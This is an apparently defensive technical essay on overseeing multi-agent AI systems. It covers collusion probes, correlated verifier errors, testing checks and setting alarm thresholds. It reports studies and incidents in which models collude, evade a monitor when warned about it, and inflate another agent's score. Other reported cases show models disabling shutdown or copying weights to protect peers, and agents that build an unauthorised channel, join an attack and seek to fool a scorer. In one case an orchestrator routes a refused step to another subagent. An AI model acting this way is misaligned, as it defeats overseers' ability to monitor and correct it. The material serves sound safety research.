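In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this on the same 50 scenarios and a new set of code reviews, mainly with the open-weight model Qwen3-14B.

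NARCBench scores a committee after the vote, when the result may already reveal the collusion. A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman's first change was therefore to have the monitor give its verdict before the vote. They scored every attempt, including those that later failed.

The researchers also added agents that refused to collude. These agents received the same instruction to collude, along with a note that they had decided against it. The NARCBench-style probe couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but it relied mostly on the prompt. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and reran the probe, its AUC fell to 0.61.

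A further experiment tested whether activations also reflect the agent's decision. Other agents received the instruction, and each chose whether to join the scheme. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. All of them had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups couldn't rely on the instruction. The table compares this probe with the one trained on instructed colluders and refusers.

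| Test | Trained on instructed agents | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, full text (AUC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders against refusers, instruction removed (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose, joined against refused (AUC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The drop to 0.61 may exaggerate the problem, because a probe may work badly on text unlike its training data. On code reviews and with two other models, the AUC without the instruction was between 0.75 and 0.80. The instruction therefore accounts for most but not all of the signal.

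The 45% in the last row comes from a version with extra honest examples. Adding more examples of agents joining didn't improve detection. Such a monitor would be hard to use where collusion is rare. If collusion occurred in one job in 1,000, the monitor would raise about 45 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones over 100,000 jobs.

In a further test, the researchers trained the goal into some agents' weights, so no text mentioned collusion. Both probes still ranked these agents well above honest ones, with AUCs of at least 0.93. But with their alarm thresholds unchanged, the probe trained on instructed agents flagged 21–28% of honest runs, and the probe trained on free choices caught only 14% of colluding runs.

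A probe that recognises instructions can still help find one that an attacker has planted where the harness doesn't look, but it can't establish that a subagent acted on that instruction. As with the earlier classifier, a company that rents its models can rarely use such a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55% at the same threshold.

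The public discussion alone was not enough to detect collusion reliably. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Even a classifier given every agent's stated position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Mutual approval without instruction

The colluders in these experiments were assigned that role, but some agents collude without being assigned to. *PROVE* (2026) describes a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents review each other's work over many rounds. An agent may accept the other's work only after checking the log, but a communication limit prevents the agents from sending it. Across ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

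*PROVE* explains how accurate feedback can teach an agent to approve work it can't check. In its version of the game, the other agent's work is correct in 87% of episodes. An agent that follows the rule must reject this work because it can't check it, so the feedback marks the rejection as wrong in those episodes. After reflecting on the feedback, the agent starts to accept the work. This looks more like a habit that both agents learn than a conspiracy, but the overseer still receives approvals for work that nobody has checked.

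Probes may not help here. On recorded cases from this game, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. But in one environment that Rose and colleagues used to study uninstructed collusion, only 2 of 229 colluding episodes mentioned the coordination in the transcript. Rose and colleagues' probes carried over only partly to such cases.

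The game resembles an orchestrator's team only if the same agents keep working together and remember the feedback, but most subagents start with a fresh context. A permanent pair of coding and reviewing agents, each with its own memory, is much closer to the game.

### Models that protect other models

A verifier may also cover for another agent without any agreement between them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some tasks, the model had to grade another AI agent that would be shut down if its score was too low. In others, it managed the server that held the agent's weights. The models sometimes inflated the score, disabled the shutdown or copied the weights elsewhere, at rates of up to 99%. They did this more often after cooperating well with the other agent, but they also did it after finding the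 agent uncooperative.

Dawn Song, who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts didn't mention protecting anyone. The models learned about the relationship from documents they read during the task. Protecting another agent in this way defeats a verifier as effectively as collusion does, though it isn't strictly collusion because the protected agent need not do anything.

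A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect for most scenarios in five of the models, but the size was less consistent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, it found no significant difference in how strongly the models protected the two. This suggests a general reluctance to cause someone's removal rather than a special loyalty among AI models.

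These scenarios make the consequences for the other agent unusually prominent. A subagent that counts rows in two tables has no reason to think its answer will lead to a shutdown. The risk is greater in a system where agents grade one another and the operator replaces those with low scores.

### Collusion outside the laboratory

The clearest real case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, mentioned earlier for its faked tool calls. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. No person had told them to cooperate. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated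 scorer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which agents learned to work together on shared tasks, and then did the same in settings where they should have worked alone. An orchestrator's subagents may behave similarly if their models had similar training. The agents also took instructions from one another. One agent paused after recognising that an action would be unauthorised, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

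The agents still ran under conditions far from those of an ordinary job, with reduced safeguards and, in some cases, for several days. OpenAI later found that the instructions and harness of its public product can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same tests. The incident shows that agents can collude on a large scale without being told to, but its numbers don't measure how often three subagents moving customer records would collude.

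Committees in laboratory experiments discuss a single question, as in the debates described earlier, so results from these experiments apply best where one subagent judges another's work.

### Routing messages through the orchestrator

If all messages pass through the orchestrator, the harness can record them, and subagents have no private channel like the one NARCBench's colluders used to make plans. The harness also has to prevent subagents from building another channel. The agents in the July incident had no permitted way to communicate, but they built a channel out of a shared internal service. In the running example, subagents could leave messages for each other in the new database or the website's code, so the harness needs to control access to those as well.

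The orchestrator can make matters worse by forwarding only summaries. A verifier that receives "copied all 4,000 records" without the log is in the same position as the agents in Shi and colleagues' game, which is another reason to give it the log. The harness should also accept "could not verify" as an answer and hold the deletion until someone has checked the copy. Feedback should depend on whether the verifier examined the evidence, because rewarding correct guesses teaches it to guess.

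Recording the agents' reasoning could also help, where the model's provider makes it available. OpenAI had monitors that read reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved these monitors, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

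### Limiting shared memory

The evidence for restricting agents' interaction history is more direct. *PROVE* reports that Shi and colleagues reduced collusion this way, though the restriction also removes the memory that makes agents useful on long projects.

A verifier loses little by starting afresh for each job, because it doesn't need to know which subagent did the work, how well the two cooperated before, or what will happen to that subagent after a bad verdict. Withholding these facts should also weaken the verifier's tendency to protect other agents, but may not remove it, since the models in Potter and colleagues' experiments protected even uncooperative agents.

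### Mixing models

Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes, and in TrustFork, corrections from another model family were more effective. Mixing models is much less certain to prevent collusion, because agents that can read the same language can reach an agreement regardless of who built them. In the July attack, about 95% of the agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models cooperated. Both came from the same company, so the incident doesn't show whether models from different developers would also collude.

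The case for using a different model as the monitor is stronger. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and acknowledged they couldn't rule out that it had misled them about the agents, some of which were its own copies.

### Comparing independent answers

The orchestrator could have two verifiers check the same copy without communicating with each other or with the database subagent. A colluding subagent would then have to influence both. None of these experiments measured how much this helps, and the method fails if the verifiers independently decide to protect the subagent.

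The harness can also look for collusion by judging several subagents' logs together. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack divided among several agents got past monitors that checked one agent at a time, unless the defender knew which agents belonged together. An orchestrator's harness has this information because it started all the subagents.

Ordinary code, such as the harness's own row count, is the most independent check because no verifier can suppress its result. For checks that are too slow or expensive to repeat every time, the harness can audit a random sample. If two agents habitually approve each other's faulty work and the harness rechecks 10% of their jobs, the chance that it selects at least one of 20 faulty jobs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sampling is too weak a safeguard for deleting the old table, because a single faulty approval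 is enough to lose the 37 records.

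## Preparing for failure of the orchestrator itself

Many safety checks depend on the orchestrator, so one fault there can make several of them ineffective at once. For example, even an honest verifier is of little use if the orchestrator ignores its warning. The orchestrator is therefore a potential single point of failure, a part whose failure alone defeats the whole system's protection.

### Five ways the orchestrator can fail

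| Failure | Example with the customer records | Effect on the orchestrator's checking |
|---|---|---|
| It misjudges | It takes "move" as permission to delete the old table | It reviews the deletion and approves it |
| Something it reads misleads it | It obeys an instruction planted in a return | An attacker influences both the briefs and the reviews |
| It is overloaded | It loses track of the 37 missing records | It reviews without the facts it needs, or skips the review |
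| It puts finishing before checking | It gives a step that one subagent refused to another | It receives a warning and works around it |
| It stops working | Its process crashes while the email subagent is sending | Nobody reviews what the subagents do |

A crash leaves the subagents running without any central check. Overload can have the same effect if the orchestrator gets stuck in a loop or ends its work early while subagents carry on. In the other three cases, a central check still runs but gives the wrong result. This can be harder to deal with than a crash, which is easy to detect, because a wrong approval looks like any other approval. Limits and classifiers in the harness keep working in all five cases if they don't depend on the orchestrator.

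A run from TrustFork, the benchmark with one risky subagent, shows how an orchestrator can work around a refusal. Mao and colleagues had Kimi-K2.6 coordinate a change to a computer's hosts file, which matches website names to addresses. One subagent refused to add an unknown entry because of the security risk. The orchestrator then asked a second subagent to inspect and apply the change. The second subagent declared the change safe and made it, and the orchestrator never called the two other available subagents. The harness could prevent this by recording the refused action and blocking it until the user decides, whichever subagent attempts it next.

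### How often the orchestrator is at fault

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure where agent teams go wrong when nobody attacks them. They built four systems, for research reports, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, and ran them on seven benchmarks. They then labelled the failures by hand as either bad planning by the orchestrator or bad tool use by a subagent. Subagents accounted for only 32.4% of failures on average. The orchestrator's share ranged from about 64% in web browsing to 79% in document retrieval, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports.

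These figures probably overstate the orchestrator's share. The orchestrator tries to repair subagents' mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues note that some of those mistakes then become extra work for it and look like its own failures. All four systems used GPT-4o as the orchestrator, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. The figures also measure failures to complete a task, so they don't mean that two-thirds of dangerous actions would start with the orchestrator.

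A larger experiment in the same paper used 679 synthetic tasks and mostly newer models. GPT-5 scored 92.7 out of 100 for noticing and recovering from subagents' errors, but got only 25.1% of its own steps right. So an orchestrator can be good at catching other agents' errors and still make many itself.

More reasoning didn't help either. When the researchers switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, it used about 69% fewer tokens, and its share of correct steps rose to 30.2%. They attribute this to long reasoning crowding out the instructions and reports in the model's context. If they are right, telling an overloaded orchestrator to think harder about safety could make things worse.

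### A supervisor that approved too much

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real case of one agent supervising another. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Claudius gave discounts and free goods to almost anyone who pressed for them, so in the second phase the companies added another agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

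After Seymour arrived as supervisor, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. It denied more than 100, so it must have approved at least 800 or so, roughly 89% of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the full price instead of part of it, as a discount does.

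Some of those 800 approvals may have been reasonable, so 89% isn't a miss rate. Anthropic still concludes that Seymour wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. The shop became more profitable, but it also got newer models and better tools.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the poor supervision. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. The company also suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Both weaknesses may have affected the agents' response when an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January. Neither agent saw a problem, and Seymour called the idea "brilliant". Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

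Seymour also gave up its authority because of a forged document. Wall Street Journal reporters tested the shop in their newsroom, and one of them showed Claudius fake board minutes suspending Seymour's power to approve decisions. According to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, Claudius told Seymour about the suspension, and Seymour accepted it after the two discussed it. Everything in the shop then became free. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context had filled up, so overload may have made the deception easier.

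A fixed procedure helped more than the supervisor did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering any request for a new product. For the customer records, an equivalent would be to compare the two tables before every deletion, whether or not the orchestrator considers it necessary.

### Why similar models miss the same things

Two checkers have correlated errors if a case that fools one is more likely than usual to fool the other. The problem is worst when a model checks itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

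Using a different model doesn't remove the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect relationship). Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges, but the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

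Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In their data on 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In their data on 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

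Later studies report the correlation between checkers' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two checkers always fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, reports 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used models' activations to read their verdicts on factual claims and other texts, and found 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

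### What a second check adds

Two checks both miss a dangerous action only if the first misses it and the second then misses it too. The joint miss rate is therefore

first check's miss rate × second check's miss rate on what the first missed

Suppose two checks each miss 17% of dangerous actions, as auto mode did with real overeager actions. If their errors are independent, the second misses 17% of what gets past the first, so together they miss 2.9% (0.17 × 0.17). If the second instead misses half of what gets past the first, together they miss 8.5% (0.17 × 0.5), so adding the second check only halves the risk.

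The measured correlations suggest that a half is closer to reality than 17%. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the joint miss rate. When both checks have the same miss rate m and their errors have correlation ρ, it simplifies to

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the joint miss rate of independent checks, and the second is the increase due to correlation. The table applies the formula to two checks that each miss 17%.

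| Correlation | Where it comes from | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checks | 2.9% |
| 0.26 | Different families, Gorbett and colleagues | 6.6% |
| 0.36 | Same family, Gorbett and colleagues | 8.0% |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families, Kohli | 8.4% |
| 0.53 | Same family, *SynthAVE* | 10.4% |
| 1 | Checks that always fail together | 17% |

A joint miss rate of 8.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. None of these correlations comes from judgments of dangerous actions, so a designer can use the table to see how much independence matters, but not to predict a particular system's miss rate.

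Adding a second check also increases false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and the system stops an action if either check blocks it. If their errors are independent, the system blocks 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of harmless actions. In a job with 20 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 64% with one check to 87% with two. If the errors are correlated, the increase is somewhat smaller, because the checks more often block the same action, which causes only one stop.

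The system could instead block an action only when both checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, this would cut false alarms to 0.25%, but the system would miss any dangerous action that either check misses, which is 31% of them. Designers therefore have to choose which error to reduce. Blocking when either check flags the action makes sense before deleting the old table, because a miss would do far more harm than a delay. For routine edits to the website's code, one check may be enough.

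Adding checks of the same kind helps less and less because, as Han points out, the errors that reach a later check are the ones the earlier checks missed. In Han's example, half of all answers are wrong and each check misses 30% of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the checks had a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% would be wrong, about 20 times as many. If some errors are missed by every model of a certain kind, adding more checks by such models won't catch them. Each extra check can also reject correct answers, so a long series may eventually do more harm than good. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

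### Choosing a checker the orchestrator can't influence

The most important remedy is a checker that the orchestrator can't influence. Like the verifier described earlier, it needs the user's request and the logs, and the harness has to start it and enforce its verdict. If the orchestrator chose the evidence or could overrule the result, whatever had misled the orchestrator could also defeat the checker. Planted text may still reach the checker, because it has to read some of what the agents produced, but the attack then has to work on two models with different instructions.

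Separation alone does less to catch honest mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. When the model that had written them reviewed them, using a fresh session gave no statistically significant improvement over continuing the original conversation.

Two fresh reviews by the original model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a fresh review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

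Gorbett and colleagues' results also suggest that a checker's accuracy matters more than its model family. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly under another way of reading their verdicts. A designer should therefore choose the most accurate checker, and prefer one from a different family when the candidates are about equally accurate.

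Several supervisors voting together add less than their number suggests. If n checkers have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For Kohli's nine models, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. In *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of models and prompts amounted to about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling on this number, and with a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Kohli's panel never did meaningfully better than its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous vote to delete the old table would be weaker evidence than it seems.

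Han advises making the checks differ in more than the model, for example in the evidence they use. The harness's own comparison of the two tables differs in this way.

### Stopping safely when the orchestrator fails

A second model or a vote won't help if the orchestrator crashes and the subagents get no signal to wait. *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns about coordinating software that runs as a single copy and keeps its records only in memory, because a failure loses track of the work and disrupts every agent at once. AWS recommends backup copies and durable records.

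AWS also recommends designing agents so that, during a brief outage, they can finish work they have already started. This makes a system more reliable, but it also means that agents continue without central supervision. The harness should therefore let them continue only work that a person can undo later. If the orchestrator crashes, the database subagent can go on copying rows, but deleting the old table and sending the customer emails have to wait.

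A simple safeguard is to make permission for an irreversible action expire after a minute or so unless someone renews it. If the orchestrator crashes, the permission lapses even if nobody notices. Each renewal should require a fresh approval of the particular action, not just a signal that the orchestrator is still running, because an orchestrator stuck in a loop can keep sending that signal.

Restarting the orchestrator can also repeat completed work. Suppose it crashes after the email subagent has written to 1,500 of the 4,000 customers. A new orchestrator that has only the original request might start again from the first name on the list. The harness needs to save the completed actions, the user's limits and any unresolved warnings, and pass them to the replacement.

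Stopping can also cause harm. If the website already reads from the new database while 37 customer records are missing, halting the job leaves those customers unable to sign in. The plan should keep the system usable wherever the job might stop, for example by leaving the website on the old database until the copy has passed its checks.

### When to involve a person

AWS recommends referring conflicts to a person when the system can't resolve them. A system with an independent checker should also involve a person when the orchestrator tries again to carry out an action the checker refused, or when a crash interrupts an irreversible action.

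The harness should contact the person directly, because a misled orchestrator might describe the problem wrongly or not mention it. The person also needs to be able to stop the work without the agents' cooperation. In Project Vend, staff persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had won an election to become the shop's chief executive. The people running the project had to give the role back to Seymour.

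### Would a system without an orchestrator be safer?

One alternative to relying on an orchestrator is to let the subagents coordinate as equals. An attacker who takes over one agent then doesn't automatically control the briefs for all the others, and one crash needn't stop the whole job.

But the system still needs a way to settle disagreements. AWS warns that agents without an arbiter produce deadlocks and inconsistent results when they compete for the same resource. Zhu and colleagues note that such systems can also get stuck in endless conversations. If the coding subagent assesses the new site as not ready and the email subagent assesses it as ready, neither has the authority to hold the emails. In the comparison of team structures described earlier, debating peers also amplified errors more than agents under an orchestrator did, though that study measured task errors, not safety.

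Subagents that all run on the same model will still tend to make the same errors if the orchestrator is removed. Direct messages between subagents also give planted instructions more ways to spread and make collusion harder to detect.

A better design keeps the orchestrator but divides its powers. The orchestrator splits up the work and combines the results, the harness enforces permissions, an independent checker can veto irreversible actions, and only the user can lift a veto. A hijacked orchestrator could still waste time or give the user a false answer, but it couldn't delete the old table by itself.

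This arrangement makes the harness a single point of failure instead. That is an improvement, because ordinary code doesn't change its rules in response to text it reads, and a designer can make it block an action whenever something goes wrong. A bug could still disable several limits at once, so the most important ones should also exist outside the harness. For example, the old database's own server can reject every deletion from the database subagent's account.

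## Testing the checks and setting their thresholds

A bug in the harness or a gap in what a classifier detects can go unnoticed until a dangerous action gets through. A designer can find such faults earlier by deliberately causing failures in a copy of the system, where they do no damage. These tests also provide the error rates the designer needs to decide how strict each check should be.

### A test procedure

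The tester starts by listing the harms that matter, then plants a possible cause for each. For the customer records, the list might begin like this:

| Harm | What the tester plants | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The old table disappears before the copy is complete | A subagent that loses 37 records and reports success | The harness's row count, the verifier, the user's approval |
| Customer data leaves the company | An instruction in a customer's notes field | The limit on destinations, the classifier |
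| Customers receive a link to a fake login page | A subagent that changes the link in the email | A check on the email's content, the user's approval |

The planted subagents should include both faulty ones, which make mistakes, and misled ones, which obey someone else's instructions, because a check that catches the first kind may miss the second.

Next, the tester measures each check alone, using recorded briefs, actions and returns, some dangerous and some harmless. The dangerous actions have to reach the check even if the agent would normally refuse to take them, as in the *Bounded Agents* experiment. Otherwise, a cautious model can make a useless check look effective.

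The tester also has to confirm that each check can respond at all. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a production platform on which agents write, test and repair software. When the platform's developers add a guard after a failure, they reintroduce the fault that caused it and see whether the guard responds. They deleted two guards that no reintroduced fault could trigger.

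The tester then runs complete jobs through the whole system, using jobs with a planted attack to measure the attack success rate and harmless jobs to measure how much useful work the checks prevent. Each job needs fresh copies of the databases and logs. On Shaikh and colleagues' platform, one test required exactly one event in a log, but the log held three because it still contained events from earlier runs, so correct work failed the test.

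After that, the tester removes one check at a time and repeats the jobs. Suppose harm occurs in 2 of 100 jobs with every check in place, in 15 without the limit on destinations, and still in 2 without the verifier. The limit clearly prevents harm, but the verifier may be useless, or the harness's row count may be catching the same faults first. The tester can find out which by removing the verifier and the row count together.

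Removing a check can also break the ones that depend on it. The platform has a mode that skips several checks for components too large to divide. In that mode, a final check rejected a finished run that the verifier had approved, because it required a record that only a skipped stage produces. The developers chose the mode for technical reasons, not at random, so the results don't show how much each skipped check normally helps.

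Every change of model requires repeating the whole procedure, because some of the protection may have come from the old model or its provider. Changes to the prompts, tools or harness are also good reasons to repeat it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a check has the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. The check would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one in six of its alarms would be real.

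This share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all actions that are dangerous. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about two in three alarms would be real. If only one were dangerous, about one in 49 would be. A test set in which half the cases are dangerous makes the check look more reliable than it would be in use, because more than 99% of its alarms in the test would be real. The tester therefore has to estimate the base rate from real use and combine it with the error rates from the test.

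### Stricter and looser thresholds

Many checks give each action a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. The table compares a strict and a loose setting on the same 10,000 actions. The strict setting uses the published rates for auto mode's first stage alone, and the rates for the loose setting are invented.

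| Setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6.6% | 8.5% | 9.3 of 10 | 849 | 1 in 92 |
| Middle | 17% | 0.4% | 8.3 of 10 | 40 | 1 in 6 |
| Loose | 40% | 0.05% | 6 of 10 | 5 | More than half |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches about one more dangerous action and blocks about 800 more harmless ones. But if only 50 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, applying the strict setting to those alone would cause about four false alarms.

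A simple rule helps to decide what an alarm should do. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, H the cost of the harm and F the cost of wrongly stopping the action, blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

If one alarm in six is real, stopping on an alarm is justified only when the harm it would prevent is more than five times as bad as a wrongful stop. If one in 92 is real, the harm has to be more than 91 times as bad. Deleting the only complete copy of the customer records would be bad enough to justify stopping in either case.

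A warning makes sense when the action is easy to undo or has already happened.

Asking a person is most useful when the person knows something the check can't find out, such as whether the user wants the old table deleted. But the person can also miss dangerous actions. If a person reviews all 48 alarms in the example and wrongly approves a quarter of the dangerous actions, the system stops about six of them instead of eight. A person who gets 858 alarms from the strict setting will probably do worse.

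### How many cases a test needs

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, of which the check missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 9% to 30%, so the check in the example might catch from seven to nine of the ten dangerous actions. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because it comes from 10,000 actions, and its interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%.

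Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty about a check's miss rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a higher rate would be unlikely to produce a perfect result. A check that caught all 52 cases could still have a miss rate of nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is below about 1% takes 300 trials without a miss.

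Comparing two versions of a check takes even more cases. Suppose a new version lowers the true miss rate from 17% to 10%. If each version gets its own set of dangerous cases, each set needs about 370 cases to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Running both versions on the same cases usually requires fewer.

Real dangerous actions are too rare to supply enough test cases. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the company would have to record 300,000 actions to collect 300 dangerous ones. Testers can plant enough cases to make up the number, but they learn far less from 300 rewordings of one attack than from 300 different attacks. The formulas also assume the cases are a random sample, but an attacker will look for whatever the sample left out.

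### Checks that block correct work

A false-alarm rate counts each blocked action once, but an agent may keep trying after a block. Shaikh and colleagues studied 147 incidents on their platform, spread over 81 identified runs. In twelve of the incidents, the software that enforces the rules blocked correct work. In the worst one, the software misidentified the files containing a defect and restricted the agent to the wrong ones. The agent couldn't even read the file it needed to repair, and it used 107 turns without getting any change accepted.

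Another fault was in a guard meant to stop agents that were no longer making progress. It compared the name of the failing test from one round to the next, but that name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the guard stopped every such repair on the third round. In one run, the number of finished components fell from six out of six to three, although the agent working on the main component needed only one more entry to pass.

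Adding a check can create a new fault of this kind. The developers began launching each finished application and testing it as a user's browser would, which exposed three defects that every other check had missed. But the new test didn't send the login information that the application expected. The application correctly refused access, and the agent spent about an hour and six attempts trying to repair something that wasn't broken.

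The developers' remedy is to test thirteen of the platform's checks every time it starts. The platform runs them on examples of work known to be correct, which takes about 36 milliseconds, and refuses to start if any check rejects an example. The small company could easily do the same with recorded actions from earlier database moves that went well.

The study is observational and covers one platform, whose builders also diagnosed the incidents. They were more likely to record interesting failures, so twelve out of 147 is not a false-alarm rate. The platform also enforces unusually many rules, so it has more chances to block correct work. The incidents are good evidence that such failures happen and can be serious, but not good evidence of how often they happen elsewhere or how well the remedies work.

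### Faults that cause no error

Many common software safeguards react to errors, for example by retrying a failed step or stopping after several failures. In another incident on the platform, an agent that verified work made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so guards that counted errors could not catch the loop, and it ended only when a person stopped the run. The platform now also checks for repetition, such as four identical calls.

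*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied silent failures by planting five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out. It then presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles. The table shows how often the final result was still correct in 30 runs of each fault in each version.

| Planted fault | Arithmetic | Loan application |
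|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed visibly, the model did the calculation itself. It never recovered from the last three faults, and retrying only repeated the error and delayed its detection. Two other Claude models showed nearly the same pattern on the arithmetic version. A tester who plants only crashes and failed tools would therefore greatly overestimate how well the system handles faults.

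Chen and colleagues also measured how far an error spreads. For the four faults other than the failed tool, the average number of later steps affected rose from 0.9 in a three-step chain to 4.7 in a seven-step one. Much of this increase follows from the design, because each step uses the previous step's result.

Another experiment supports giving a checker its own evidence. The model recovered from 67% of the silent faults when it had the correct earlier value and permission to correct anomalies, but from only 8% when it had permission without the value.

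These results all come from a single model playing every role in turn, with the faults written into its prompts. The percentages don't predict how often a real team would recover, but a tester could usefully plant the same kinds of fault.

### From one model to a team

A model that finds errors well when tested alone may do worse in a group, though the evidence for this is thin. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports a small pilot in which groups of five agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. With Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine groups found at least one error in the first round, five of eight in the second and one of nine in the third.

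Fukui writes that the model can review code in isolation, but the pilot results include no agent working alone on the same specification. Software scored the reviews by searching for keywords, which is a crude measure. In the main experiment, the software found at least one keyword in every review of a specification without planted errors. Groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% throughout. The pilot is a reason to repeat a checker's test inside the team, but it doesn't show how much ability a model loses in a team.

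### When a model suspects a test

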